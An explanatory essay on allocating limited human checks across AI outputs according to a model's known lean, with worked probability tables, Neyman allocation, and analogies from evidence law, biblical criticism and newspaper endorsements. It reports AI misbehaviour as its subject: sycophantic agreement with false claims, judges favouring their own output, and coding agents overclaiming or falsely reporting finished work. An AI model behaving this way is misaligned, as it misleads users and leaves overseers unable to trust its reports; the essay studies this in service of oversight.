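# Should AI outputs that match a model's known biases be checked more heavily?

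## What does it mean to check outputs by the direction of a model's bias?

An AI model marks practice questions and tells each user whether their answer is right. Of its 1,000 verdicts, 600 read "you are right" and 400 read "you are wrong". A reviewer has time to check 200. Past experience suggests that the model tends to tell users they are right, including some who are wrong. Should most of the checks go to the "you are right" verdicts?

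Directional checking means examining a larger share of the outputs that follow a model's usual lean than of the outputs that go against it. It is part of human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, by monitoring the system and intervening where something needs correcting. Oversight includes error detection, which means finding bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. People can rarely do this for everything a model produces. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which the model's judgments are cheap but of uneven and unknown reliability, human judgments are costly, and someone has to decide how to allocate the human effort. AI safety researchers treat this as part of scalable oversight,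 a term that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on making good use of limited human supervision.

A check is an examination of one output that takes time or effort and shows, perfectly or imperfectly, whether the output is right. For the marking model, it might mean working through the question by hand. The check rate of a class of outputs is the share of that class that the reviewer checks. Whether a checking policy is directional depends on these rates, not on the number of checks. If the reviewer checks 120 of the 600 "you are right" verdicts and 80 of the 400 others, more of the checks are of "you are right" verdicts, but the rate is 20% in both classes, so the policy has no direction. If the reviewer checks 160 and 40 instead, the rates are about 27% and 10%, and the policy is directional because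 it checks "you are right" verdicts at a higher rate.

### How a model comes to lean

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it on example answers and feedback so that it can answer questions and follow instructions.

Much of the feedback takes the form of ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a procedure in which the developer has the model respond to a prompt, rates the response using several signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. If the people or programs rating responses favour something besides correctness, such as agreement, the model can learn to favour it too. Ratings may not be the main cause of the tendency to agree with users, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traces most of it to earlier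 stages of training.

Models also mark work by other models and by people. A model used as a judge either marks a single answer as correct or incorrect, or compares two answers and picks the better one or calls a tie. When marking single answers, a judge can make two types of mistake, passing an incorrect answer or failing a correct one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical judge that passes 30% of incorrect answers and fails 10% of correct ones. This judge has a directional bias, which means it tends to err more often one way than the other. If half the answers were correct and half incorrect, a judge that made each mistake 20% of the time would be wrong just as often, but its errors would be equally likely to go either way.

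An output is with-bias if it goes the way the model leans and against-bias if it goes the opposite way. Outputs of either kind can be right or wrong, so the reviewer needs to know the class error rate, the share of outputs in each class that are wrong. Suppose the marking model has the error rates of that hypothetical judge, and 500 of the 1,000 users answered correctly. The model tells 450 of those 500 that they are right, and it tells 150 of the 500 who answered incorrectly the same thing. So 150 of its 600 "you are right" verdicts are wrong, or a quarter, compared with 50 of its 400 "you are wrong" verdicts, or one in eight. The with-bias class has the higher error rate here, but the against-bias class would have the higher rate if nearly all the users had answered correctly.

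### Three kinds of lean

Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence supports. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used the word for responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, give the example of two users asking about intermittent fasting. One suggests that its benefits are well documented, and the assistant agrees that the evidence is encouraging. The other suggests that fasting is mostly a fad, and the assistant agrees that the case looks weak. Agreeing with the user is the with-bias output, and correcting the user is the against-bias one. The same sentence about fasting can be either, depending on what the user suggested, so a reviewer who sees only the answer cannot tell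 which it is.

Directional checking is less useful for flattery that has no checkable fact behind it. Myra Cheng (2025) distinguishes agreement with an explicit claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France, from "social sycophancy", in which the model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A reviewer can look up the capital of France, but it is much less clear how they would check "you handled that argument well".

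Self-preference is a model judging its own output more favourably than equally good output from elsewhere. Suppose a model must choose between two summaries of a meeting, one it wrote and one by a human colleague. A verdict for its own summary is with-bias, and a verdict for the colleague's is against-bias. To sort these verdicts, the reviewer needs to know who wrote each summary. The model's preference for its own work may be deserved. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) call the preference legitimate when the model's own answer is better and harmful when the other answer is objectively better.

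Optimism about task success shows up mostly in agents, models that carry out tasks using tools. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the requested change was tracking a different location from the one the agent had uploaded to, so the delivery was unfinished. A report of success is with-bias, and a report of failure or unfinished work is against-bias. Overclaiming is narrower. It means reporting work or completion that did not happen according to the model's own record, such as claiming to have read a file it never opened.

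A report that doesn't mention any gaps in the work is hard to classify. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of files to review and sorted the incomplete reviews into those that falsely claimed full coverage, those that didn't mention the gap and those that admitted it. They could do this because they had a record of every file the agent opened. A reviewer deciding what to check has only the report, and a report that omits a gap looks much like one with no gap to mention. So it makes sense to count every report that doesn't admit a gap as with-bias.

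### Other ways to spend the checks

Directional checking is one of several ways to allocate the same 200 checks. The simplest is uniform random checking, which gives every output the same chance of being checked. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) uses it as a baseline in a model where a document contains *n* claims, *f* of them false, and a verifier samples *b* of them. The chance that the sample misses every false claim is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from the *n* − *f* true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *b* from all *n*. If only five of the reviewer's 1,000 verdicts were wrong, 200 random checks would miss all five about a third of the time. But random checking requires no theory about where the errors are, and the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the error rate in the whole.

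Another option is to choose which outputs to check by the model's stated confidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe this approach for coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. A model estimates the probability that a piece of work is correct, human reviewers check work with low estimates, and the system automatically accepts work with high ones. The researchers call this dangerous if the estimates are poorly calibrated, meaning that work rated 80% likely to succeed does not succeed about 80% of the time. For an optimistic model, a high estimate is itself an output that matches its bias, so checking by confidence accepts the same reports that checking by direction would review more heavily.

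Checking by stakes means checking an output more heavily when an error would do more harm, regardless of how likely the error is. *PA-User* (2026) builds stakes into a simulated reader who accepts, verifies or discards each item based on trust, remaining effort and a weight for the subject (0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for casual explanations). With all the weights at zero, the reader accepts everything. In practice, stakes probably work best combined with some estimate of error. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) combines the two for reviewing conference papers. It directs human effort to the factors that matter most to the decision and on which the AI is worst at predicting what a human would say. It also recommends full human review of some randomly chosen cases as a safeguard.

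Many people use surprise-based checking without having chosen it. They accept an answer that matches their expectations and look harder at one that does not. Cheng and Reshidi formalize this by letting the probability of a check depend on the distance between the answer and what the user already believed. Under what they call constant verification, the probability is the same at every distance, while under surprise-based verification it rises with distance. With a sycophantic model, surprise-based checking is the reverse of directional checking. Most users expect to hear that they are right, so they scrutinize the model's corrections, which surprise them, and accept its agreement.

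Chen and colleagues come closer to directional checking when they suggest concentrating human review where harmful self-preference is most likely, which is on particularly difficult cases and the kinds of task the judge performs badly on. A directional rule would also take the verdict into account, with more checks on judgments in which the judge preferred its own output.

### Checking and discounting

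A reviewer who knows about a lean could skip the checks and simply trust with-bias outputs less. Statisticians have a formal version of this for scores. Lee and colleagues take the share of answers that a judge passes and correct it using two numbers: *q*₁, the probability that the judge passes a correct answer, and *q*₀, the probability that it fails an incorrect one. The corrected share is

(raw share + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

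The marking model passed 60% of the answers. With *q*₀ = 0.7 and *q*₁ = 0.9, the corrected figure is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%, so about 500 users were right, not 600.

Once the reviewer has learned the two error rates from a sample of answers that people have marked, they can apply that correction to any number of verdicts without further checking. But the formula can't identify the 150 users who were wrongly told they were right. Informal discounting has the same limit. Someone who knows that an assistant flatters can discount its praise of a business plan, but unless they check the plan, they can't tell whether the praise is deserved, so they discount deserved praise just as much.

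Which of them a reviewer needs depends on what the outputs are for. If the aim is to report an average, such as how well a class did on a test, discounting may be enough. If each verdict decides whether a particular student passes, correcting the average doesn't fix the wrong decisions.

### What the rule needs

Directional checking works only if the model's bias is real, its direction is known for the task, and the model does not change its outputs in response to the checking rule.

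A model is biased in a direction if its errors fall more often in that direction. A model that tells users "you are right" 60% of the time isn't necessarily biased, because 60% of the users may be right. Likewise, a model that judges answers and usually picks its own may have written the best ones. To detect bias, someone has to compare the model's outputs with correct answers and count the mistakes in each direction.

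The direction of the bias also has to hold for the task being checked. A model might flatter people about their essays but be needlessly harsh about their arithmetic. A rule based on the essays would then select the wrong arithmetic feedback for checking. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, the bias toward agreement can even reverse. A company wants its assistant to look as reliable in the user's field as it is in the fields the company advertises. If users check every answer at the same rate, the company does best when the assistant exaggerates, pushing its answers away from what the user believes. Checking such an assistant for excessive agreement would be a poor use of time.

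The last condition is the hardest to guarantee, because the checking rule can change the outputs, even if the model doesn't know the reviewer's plans. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, the change happens in training, where the company sets in advance how the assistant turns what it has learned into an answer. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy makes some of the answers sycophantic. Checking agreement more would presumably have the opposite effect, and some of that would be welcome. But it could also make a model less likely to tell people they are right when they are, and the reviewer would then be relying on a measurement of a bias that the model no longer has.

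## When is an output that follows the bias more likely to be wrong?

A model that leans towards agreement is more likely to accept a false claim than to reject a true one. Whether its agreement is wrong more often than its disagreement also depends on how many of the claims are true.

### The calculation

Suppose users put claims to a model, and the model agrees or disagrees with each one. Let *p* be the share of the claims that are true (the base rate), *a* the chance that the model agrees with a true claim, and *b* the chance that it agrees with a false one. Every output falls into one of four groups, which make up these shares of the total:

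- agreement with a true claim: *pa*
- agreement with a false claim: (1 − *p*)*b*
- disagreement with a true claim: *p*(1 − *a*)
- disagreement with a false claim: (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for working back from an observation to the probability of what lies behind it. Here it gives the error rate of each class:

share of agreements that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*b* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

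share of disagreements that are wrong = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

Take a model with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.50. It nearly always agrees with users who are right, and it also agrees with half of those who are wrong. (The figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular model.) Here is what happens to 1,000 claims at three different base rates:

| Share of claims that are true | Agreements | Wrong agreements | Disagreements | Wrong disagreements |
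|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 725 | 250 (34%) | 275 | 25 (9%) |
| 70% | 815 | 150 (18%) | 185 | 35 (19%) |
| 90% | 905 | 50 (6%) | 95 | 45 (47%) |

The model behaves the same way in every row, and only the share of users' claims that are true changes. When half the claims are true, agreement is wrong far more often than disagreement. At 70% the two error rates are about equal, and at 90% disagreement is wrong more often. With 900 true claims, a 5% chance of disputing each one produces 45 wrong disagreements. The model agrees with half of the 100 false claims, so it produces only 50 correct disagreements.

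To find where the order changes, compare the odds that each class is wrong, meaning the wrong outputs divided by the right ones. For agreement the odds are (1 − *p*)*b* / *pa*, and for disagreement they are *p*(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]. Agreement is the more error-prone class if its odds are higher. Multiplying both sides of that inequality by (1 − *p*)/*p* and by *a*/*b*, then taking the square root, gives

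(1 − *p*)/*p* > √( *a*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *b*)] ).

For the model in the table, the right-hand side is about 0.44, so agreement is more likely to be wrong than disagreement only if *p* is below about 0.70.

The crossover for the marking model from the previous section (*a* = 0.90, *b* = 0.30) is about 0.60. Half its users were correct, and its "you are right" verdicts were wrong twice as often as its "you are wrong" verdicts. If 70% had been correct, the two error rates would have been exactly swapped.

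The crossover is above one half for any model that leans towards agreement but is still more likely to agree with true claims than with false ones. Agreement is therefore always the riskier class when no more than half of the claims are true. When more than half are true, which class is riskier depends heavily on how often the model disputes true claims. If *a* were 0.99 instead of 0.95, the crossover would move from 0.70 to 0.83. If the model never disputed a true claim, its disagreements would never be wrong, and agreement would be riskier at every base rate below 100%.

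More severe sycophancy doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for checking agreement. Suppose the model agrees with 90% of false claims instead of 50%, while *a* stays at 0.95. The crossover falls to about 0.58. If 65% of the claims are true, 34% of this model's agreements are wrong, but so are 48% of its disagreements, because it disputes so few false claims that true ones make up almost half of what it disputes. Given the same claims, the less sycophantic model would be wrong in 22% of its agreements and 16% of its disagreements.

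An average base rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose half the claims come from specialists, who are right 90% of the time, and half from beginners, who are right 50% of the time. Overall, 70% of the claims are true, so a reviewer who looks only at the total will find that the model's agreements and disagreements are wrong about equally often. But 34% of its agreements with beginners are wrong, and so are 47% of its disagreements with specialists. The reviewer would do better to treat the two groups separately. These figures assume that *a* and *b* are the same for both groups, which may not be true, since a specialist's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

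Reviewers rarely know *p* directly, but they can see how often the model agrees. The model in the table agrees with 72.5% of claims when half are true, about 81% at the crossover, and 90.5% when nine in ten are true. A reviewer who knows *a* and *b* can therefore use the agreement rate to tell which side of the crossover they are on. This uses the same correction that Lee and colleagues apply to AI judges' scores. Knowing only that the model "tends to agree" isn't enough to tell whether its agreements or its disagreements are wrong more often.

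### Strong evidence that is often wrong

People often say that criticism from a flatterer means more than praise. That saying is about the strength of evidence, which a likelihood ratio measures. For the model in the table, agreement is *a*/*b* = 1.9 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and disagreement is (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) = 10 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. Neither ratio depends on the base rate, so the model's disagreement is much stronger evidence than its agreement in every row of the table, including the row where 47% of its disagreements are wrong.

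A claim from the group in which 90% are true shows how both can hold. The odds that it is true are 9:1. If the model agrees, multiplying by 1.9 gives odds of about 17:1, so the probability that the claim is true rises from 90% to 94%. If the model disagrees, the odds that the claim is false rise from 1:9 to 10:9, so the probability that it is false rises from 10% to 53%. The disagreement changes the probability far more than the agreement does, but it is still wrong about half the time.

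The likelihood ratio is useful for deciding how far to change your mind about a claim, but deciding which outputs to check requires the error rate of each class, among other things (the next section covers how to divide the checks). The argument that against-bias outputs need less checking because they are more trustworthy treats the likelihood ratio as if it were the error rate. It works when the base rate is below the crossover, but a reviewer who relies on it with well-informed users will skip the class in which nearly half the outputs are wrong.

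### Speaking against one's own interest

Lawyers have long applied this kind of reasoning to people. American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that one side offers as proof of what it asserts. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception for a "statement against interest" by someone who is unavailable to testify. The statement must be so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. According to New Jersey Courts, the state's case law treats such statements as "inherently trustworthy and reliable".

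The speaker's interest here is in staying out of prison or keeping money. The exception assumes that people almost never confess to things they didn't do, just as a model whose *a* is close to 1 almost never disputes a true claim.

The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car Reginald Harris was driving. Harris told an investigator that the drugs belonged to Williamson and that he was to leave them in a dumpster. When the investigator began arranging a delivery to catch whoever came for them, Harris admitted he had made up the dumpster story but still said he was carrying the drugs for Williamson. Harris later refused to testify, and the trial court let the investigator repeat what he had said.

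Justice O'Connor, writing for the Court, held that the exception covers only the individual remarks that damage the speaker, not the rest of the story. She observed that a lie is more convincing when the liar blends it with true statements, particularly ones that incriminate the liar. Harris gave up his only possible defence when he admitted that he knew about the cocaine. Naming Williamson did him little harm and might even have shortened his sentence.

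The same reasoning applies to an output that contains both praise and criticism. If a model biased toward flattery tells a student that two citations are in the wrong format and that the argument is excellent, the criticism of the citations goes against the bias, but it is not evidence that the praise is accurate. A reviewer who classifies the whole response as criticism will trust the praise too much.

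Justice Ginsburg, with three colleagues, went further and would have excluded everything Harris said. Police had caught him with the drugs, so denying that he knew about them was unlikely to save him. He gave up very little by confessing, and he could shift the blame as he did so. On this view, a statement that looks damaging can still serve the speaker's interest if the other things he could have said would have served it less well.

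Even a sincere confession can be mistaken. The opinion lists four dangers of hearsay: the speaker may be lying, may have misperceived the events, may misremember them, or may be misunderstood by the listener. A statement that hurts the speaker is less likely to be a lie, but the other three errors remain about as likely. Similarly, when a model disputes a true claim, it often does so because it has the facts wrong, and its tendency to agree doesn't protect against that.

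The law doesn't rely on the speaker's interest alone, either. The exception is more a reason to hear a statement than a reason to leave it unchecked. When a party in a criminal case offers a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability, the rules also require corroborating circumstances. Some courts used to ignore independent evidence when applying this test. According to the committee note to the 2024 amendment of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, they must now consider it, along with the timing of the statement and the speaker's likely motives. If a third party confesses to a crime, the court must consider evidence that places that person near the scene and any evidence that contradicts their account.

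Historians of early Christianity use a related argument, the criterion of embarrassment, which holds that an account is more likely to be true if it would have embarrassed the person who wrote it down. The usual example is the crucifixion of Jesus. The early church had an interest in a story that would hold up against its opponents, and Romans regarded crucifixion as the most shameful way to die, so his followers had little reason to make it up.

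Critics point out that it's hard to know what embarrassed people two thousand years ago. In the *Infancy Gospel of Thomas*, an early text that isn't in the Bible, the young Jesus uses supernatural powers to kill a playmate who bumped into him, and then revives him. Many Christians today would find that embarrassing, but the people who passed the story on apparently did not. A historian who assumes they did has misjudged the source's interest, and a reviewer can make the same mistake with a model. If a user says their own essay is terrible and a model that tends to flatter users agrees, its criticism follows its bias, even though criticism usually goes against that bias.

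An author may also have a hidden motive for including a detail that seems embarrassing. The gospels report that Peter, a leading disciple, denied knowing Jesus. An author might have included this as a warning to other believers, or to replace an even worse story. Since clear cases are scarce, historians usually combine the criterion with others, such as whether several independent sources report the same event.

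Embarrassment also does little to make a very improbable claim believable. Suppose the story of the playmate really had embarrassed its author, and so made the author ten times as likely to record it if it was true as if it was false. If the odds that a child had killed someone by supernatural means were one in a million before, they would now be one in 100,000. The last row of the table has a milder version of the same problem. When a model disputes what a well-informed user says, its claim is unlikely to begin with, and a likelihood ratio of 10 only makes it about as likely as not.

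### When a biased adviser says no

Political scientists have made a more positive case for biased sources. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, studied how a rational decision maker should use advice that takes resources to get and is sometimes wrong. Calvert showed that in some reasonable circumstances it makes sense to consult sources that lean a particular way, even if their advice is no easier to get and the decision maker doesn't value the bias for its own sake. This went against the conventional view that good advisers are neutral. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the harm a proposal could do in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

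Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built a model based on Calvert's that can be used to quantify this. A policy maker is considering a project worth 4 to her plus an unknown amount, which is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. The adviser knows the amount but can only say yes or no. Each adviser has their own lean, and says yes if that lean plus the unknown amount is above zero.

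An adviser who shares the policy maker's lean of 4 says no only if the unknown amount is below −4. When the policy maker hears no, she can infer that the amount averages −7, which makes the project worth −3 to her, so she drops it. An adviser who dislikes the project and has a lean of −6 says no whenever the amount is below 6. She can then infer only that the amount averages −2, so the project is still worth 2 to her and she goes ahead. If a neutral adviser said no, she would stop, but she would be giving up a project that was good for her whenever the amount was between −4 and 0. She therefore does best with an adviser who has the same lean as she does.

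A stronger lean toward the project makes each "no" more informative but rarer. An adviser with a lean of 9 says "no" only 5% of the time. That "no" is a warning of disaster, since the unknown amount then averages −9.5, but the other 95% of the time the policy maker learns almost nothing. These inferences depend on her knowing the adviser's lean. If she believes it is 4 when it is really −6, she will mistake an ordinary "no" for an alarming one and cancel a project worth 2 to her on average.

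Whether a biased source's "no" is worth more than a neutral source's depends on how the bias works. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) distinguishes distortion, in which a source misreports what it has found, from filtering, in which it selects or condenses what it has found. A newspaper filters, for example, when it reduces everything it knows about two candidates to a single endorsement.

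Suppose a source's private conclusion is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. If the source reports its conclusions faithfully, a yes and a no each have a likelihood ratio of 4. If it instead turns half of its noes into yeses at random, the ratio for a yes falls to 1.5. The ratio for a no stays at 4, because the source suppresses correct and mistaken noes at the same rate. A no from this source is therefore stronger evidence than a yes, but only as strong as a no from an equally accurate source that reports faithfully.

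Under filtering, a source answers no only when the evidence against is strong, so its no becomes stronger evidence. In the version that Gentzkow and colleagues use, the evidence follows a bell curve. If the source requires evidence one standard deviation stronger than a neutral source would before it answers no, the likelihood ratio of its no rises from 4 to about 13, while that of its yes falls to about 1.7.

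A sycophantic model's corrections deserve more trust than an unbiased model's if it contradicts users only when the evidence against them is overwhelming. If it instead gives in to users more or less at random, the corrections it still makes are no more reliable than an unbiased model's. To tell which of these a model does, a reviewer would need to know how often it disputes true claims as well as how often it agrees with false ones.

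### Newspaper endorsements

Newspaper endorsements can show whether people discount outputs that follow a known bias. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. A newspaper's interest here is the political preference of its owners or readers. If readers allow for that, they should pay little attention when a left-leaning paper endorses the Democrat and more when it endorses the Republican.

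In the months before each election, survey interviewers asked hundreds of people a day which newspaper they read most and how they planned to vote. The researchers knew the date of each endorsement, so they could compare readers interviewed before it with readers of the same paper interviewed after it. They had 166 newspapers for 2000, 212 for 2004 and 32,014 respondents, 12% of whom were interviewed after the endorsement. To measure how surprising each endorsement was, they first estimated every paper's probability of backing the Democrat from its ownership and its readers' preferences before the endorsement.

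The *New York Times*, which had an estimated 90% chance of endorsing Al Gore in 2000, did so and won over about 0.5% of its readers, by the researchers' estimate. The *Denver Post*, which had a 35% chance, also endorsed him and won over about 3.1%. The *Chicago Sun-Times* unexpectedly endorsed George W. Bush, with an estimated effect of 2.7%. When the researchers treated all endorsements as equally credible, they found no statistically significant effect. When they included both the endorsement itself and its credibility, only credibility mattered. They concluded that readers filter out a newspaper's bias.

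The researchers calculated the figures for individual newspapers from one overall estimate of the relationship between credibility and influence. They didn't measure the change among *Denver Post* readers separately. The relationship remained, and was stronger, when they looked only at politically moderate readers. It was weaker when they allowed for a separate trend at each newspaper. When they estimated the two elections separately, it was statistically significant for 2004 but not for 2000. It also lost significance when they estimated a paper's lean from the preferences of everyone in its area instead of those of its readers. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2011), the version published in a journal, reports the same main finding.

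A larger problem with using this test to decide what to check is that the study measured whether endorsements changed readers' minds, and no answer key shows which endorsements were right. A surprising endorsement might reflect something other than the candidate's quality. For example, a campaign visit to a city might win over its newspaper and its voters at about the same time. The researchers thought this was unlikely to explain much, because newspapers tend to publish their endorsements at similar points in each campaign, but they couldn't rule it out.

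In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, had 201 Americans guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of ten after hearing from one of two experts. The "blue" expert either knew the colour and reported it truthfully, or didn't know and said blue. So if the blue expert said red, the ball was certainly red. This is the extreme case, in which an output that goes against the bias is never wrong, and the instructions gave participants enough information to work this out.

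Many of them didn't. In the version with eight blue balls in the urn and equally reliable experts, participants still guessed blue 14.5% of the time after the blue expert had said red. Across the experiment, their stated beliefs generally moved too little after a report that went against the expert's bias and too much after one that followed it. Participants chose which expert to hear from, which makes this pattern harder to interpret, and they earned nothing extra for stating their beliefs accurately. Still, the pattern is the opposite of the filtering that Knight and Chiang inferred from the surveys. Newspaper readers may have had years to learn which way their paper leans, while the participants had five rounds with an expert described to them in percentages. A new user of an AI model is probably closer to the participants' situation, but usually isn't given any percentages.

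## How should a limited number of checks be divided?

A reviewer may check outputs to find and correct the wrong ones, or to learn how often the model is wrong. How the checks should be divided depends on the aim.

### What a check is worth

When the aim is to catch errors, a check is worth making if

class error rate × chance the check finds the error × harm avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose 34% of a model's agreements are wrong, a check catches 90% of errors, and correcting an error saves the user $20. The average check saves about $6, so it is worth making if the reviewer's time costs less than that.

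Finding an error usually prevents only part of the harm it would have done, because the error still has to be fixed. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI and then decides how hard to check the result. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail. In one of the paper's examples, success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure, and the worker succeeds 75% of the time when redoing the task. Finding an error is therefore worth 10.5 points, minus the effort of redoing the task. The employer has 26 points at stake and bears less of the burden, so it would want more checking than the worker has reason to do.

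When some errors do more harm than others, it can be better to check the class with the lower error rate. Suppose users forward suspicious emails to a model and say that each one is a scam. Half of the users are right, and the model behaves like the one in the previous section, agreeing with 95% of true claims and 50% of false ones. So 34% of its agreements and 9% of its disagreements are wrong. A wrong agreement leads the user to delete a genuine email, which costs them $10, say, while a wrong disagreement leads them to trust a scam and lose $100. A perfect check then saves an average of $3.45 on an agreement and $9.09 on a disagreement. With 200 checks, the reviewer would save about $690 by checking only agreements, $1,000 by checking both classes at the same rate, and $1,820 by checking only disagreements. Agreements are about 3.8 times as likely to be wrong, so checking disagreements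 prevents more harm once a wrong disagreement does more than about 3.8 times as much harm as a wrong agreement.

Checking time matters in the same way. A disagreement usually includes a specific objection to the user's claim, which gives the reviewer somewhere to start, while an agreement may include nothing to examine. If an agreement takes 20 minutes to check and a disagreement takes five, a reviewer finds about one error per hour in either class.

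### Dividing 200 checks

To isolate the effect of direction, suppose that every check is perfect, all checks take the same time and all errors do the same harm. The model produces 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer can check 200. Here is how many errors the reviewer can expect to catch at the three base rates from the previous section. "Disagreements first" means checking every disagreement before any agreements.

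| Share of claims that are true | Errors in all 1,000 outputs | Caught by uniform checking | Caught by checking only agreements | Caught by checking disagreements first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 275 | 55 | 69 | 18 |
| 70% | 185 | 37 | 37 | 38 |
| 90% | 95 | 19 | 11 | 51 |

When half the claims are true, directional checking catches 14 more errors than uniform checking, which is a useful gain but still leaves 206 errors in place. When 90% are true, directional checking catches fewer errors than checking at random. The reviewer would do far better to check all 95 disagreements, which contain 45 of the errors, and use the other 105 checks on agreements.

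How the reviewer divides the checks matters more in the bottom row because the errors are concentrated in a small class that the reviewer can check completely. At 50%, the agreements are the riskier class, but there are 725 of them, so 200 checks cover little more than a quarter.

Under these assumptions, there is no reason to split the checks until the riskier class runs out, because the 200th randomly chosen agreement is as likely to be wrong as the first.

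### When checks are imperfect

Real checks miss some errors, but they miss fewer with more effort. Huang and colleagues assume that the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. One formula they mention for this chance is 1 − exp(−*αs*), where *s* is the effort spent on the output and *α* is the checker's skill. A checker with very low skill may do best not to check at all, because even the first minute of checking isn't worth the effort.

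Diminishing returns also give a reviewer with plenty of time a reason to check both classes. If the error rates are 34% for agreements and 9% for disagreements, and the harms are equal, the formula implies that the reviewer should start with the agreements and examine each one until the chance of having found an error, if there is one, reaches about 74%. After that, another minute on an agreement is worth no more than the first minute on a disagreement.

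Reviewers can also overturn outputs that were right, which does the most damage in the class with the fewest errors. Suppose a reviewer finds every error but also overturns 5% of right outputs. In 100 checks of agreements, the reviewer would fix 34 errors and introduce about three. In 100 checks of disagreements, the reviewer would fix nine and introduce four or five, cancelling about half the benefit.

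There is little evidence on how much checking real work requires. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran four models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund and reconciling balances, and scored 5,093 pieces of output. Ahuja then calculated what share a reviewer would have to inspect, starting with the pieces in which the model was least confident, to leave no more than 1% of the pieces wrong. The reviewer would have to inspect every piece if the model stated no confidence, and 49% if it had to cite its sources and state its confidence, although this kept errors within the limit in only 17 of 20 configurations. Having the model also check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 configurations, and the work took 2.3 times as long as with none of these requirements.

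The models' confidence was a weak guide to whether their output was correct. When a correct piece of output was compared with an incorrect one, the correct one had higher confidence about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For summaries of real company filings, the figure was 52%. The study is small, and the confidence ratings come from the models themselves.

A reviewer can see an output's direction even when the model states no confidence, but using it wouldn't reduce the work much under a limit as strict as Ahuja's. To leave only 10 errors among the 1,000 outputs when half the claims are true, the reviewer would have to check 890 outputs (all 725 agreements and 165 of the disagreements), compared with about 964 if checking at random. Direction is more useful for deciding how to allocate 200 checks than for deciding which outputs are safe to skip.

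Ahuja's study also shows that a faulty check can mislead. One of the study's answer keys was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja found the problem only by investigating a result that seemed implausible.

### Measuring how often the model is wrong

Suppose the reviewer instead wants to estimate the share of all 1,000 outputs that are wrong. A class that is almost always right, or almost always wrong, needs few checks, because each one gives nearly the same result. A class in which half the outputs are wrong needs the most. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, turns this into a rule. If a class contains *N* outputs and has error rate *e*, its number of checks should be proportional to

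*N* × √( *e*(1 − *e*) ).

When half the claims are true, this comes to 725 × 0.475 ≈ 345 for the agreements and 275 × 0.287 ≈ 79 for the disagreements. The agreements therefore get 163 of the 200 checks and the disagreements get 37.

The split is the same when 90% of the claims are true. The expression above equals the square root of the number of wrong outputs in the class times the number of right ones. For a model with fixed *a* and *b*, the base rate changes that figure by the same factor in both classes, so the ratio between them is always

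√( *ab* / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] ),

which is about 4.4 here. A reviewer who wants to catch errors has to know which side of the crossover they are on. For measuring the overall error rate, they can use 163 and 37 either way. The check rates do change, because the sizes of the classes change. At a base rate of 50%, the reviewer checks 22% of agreements and 13% of disagreements. At 90%, they check 18% and 39%.

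Neyman allocation requires knowing how much the results vary within each class, and the reviewer usually has to make checks to find that out. *TS-Neyman* (2026) addresses this problem for the evaluation of AI models. A wrong guess about the variation often makes the estimate only slightly less precise. In the 50% example, the typical error of the estimate (its standard error) is 2.67 percentage points with Neyman allocation and 2.73 with proportional allocation, which checks both classes at the same rate.

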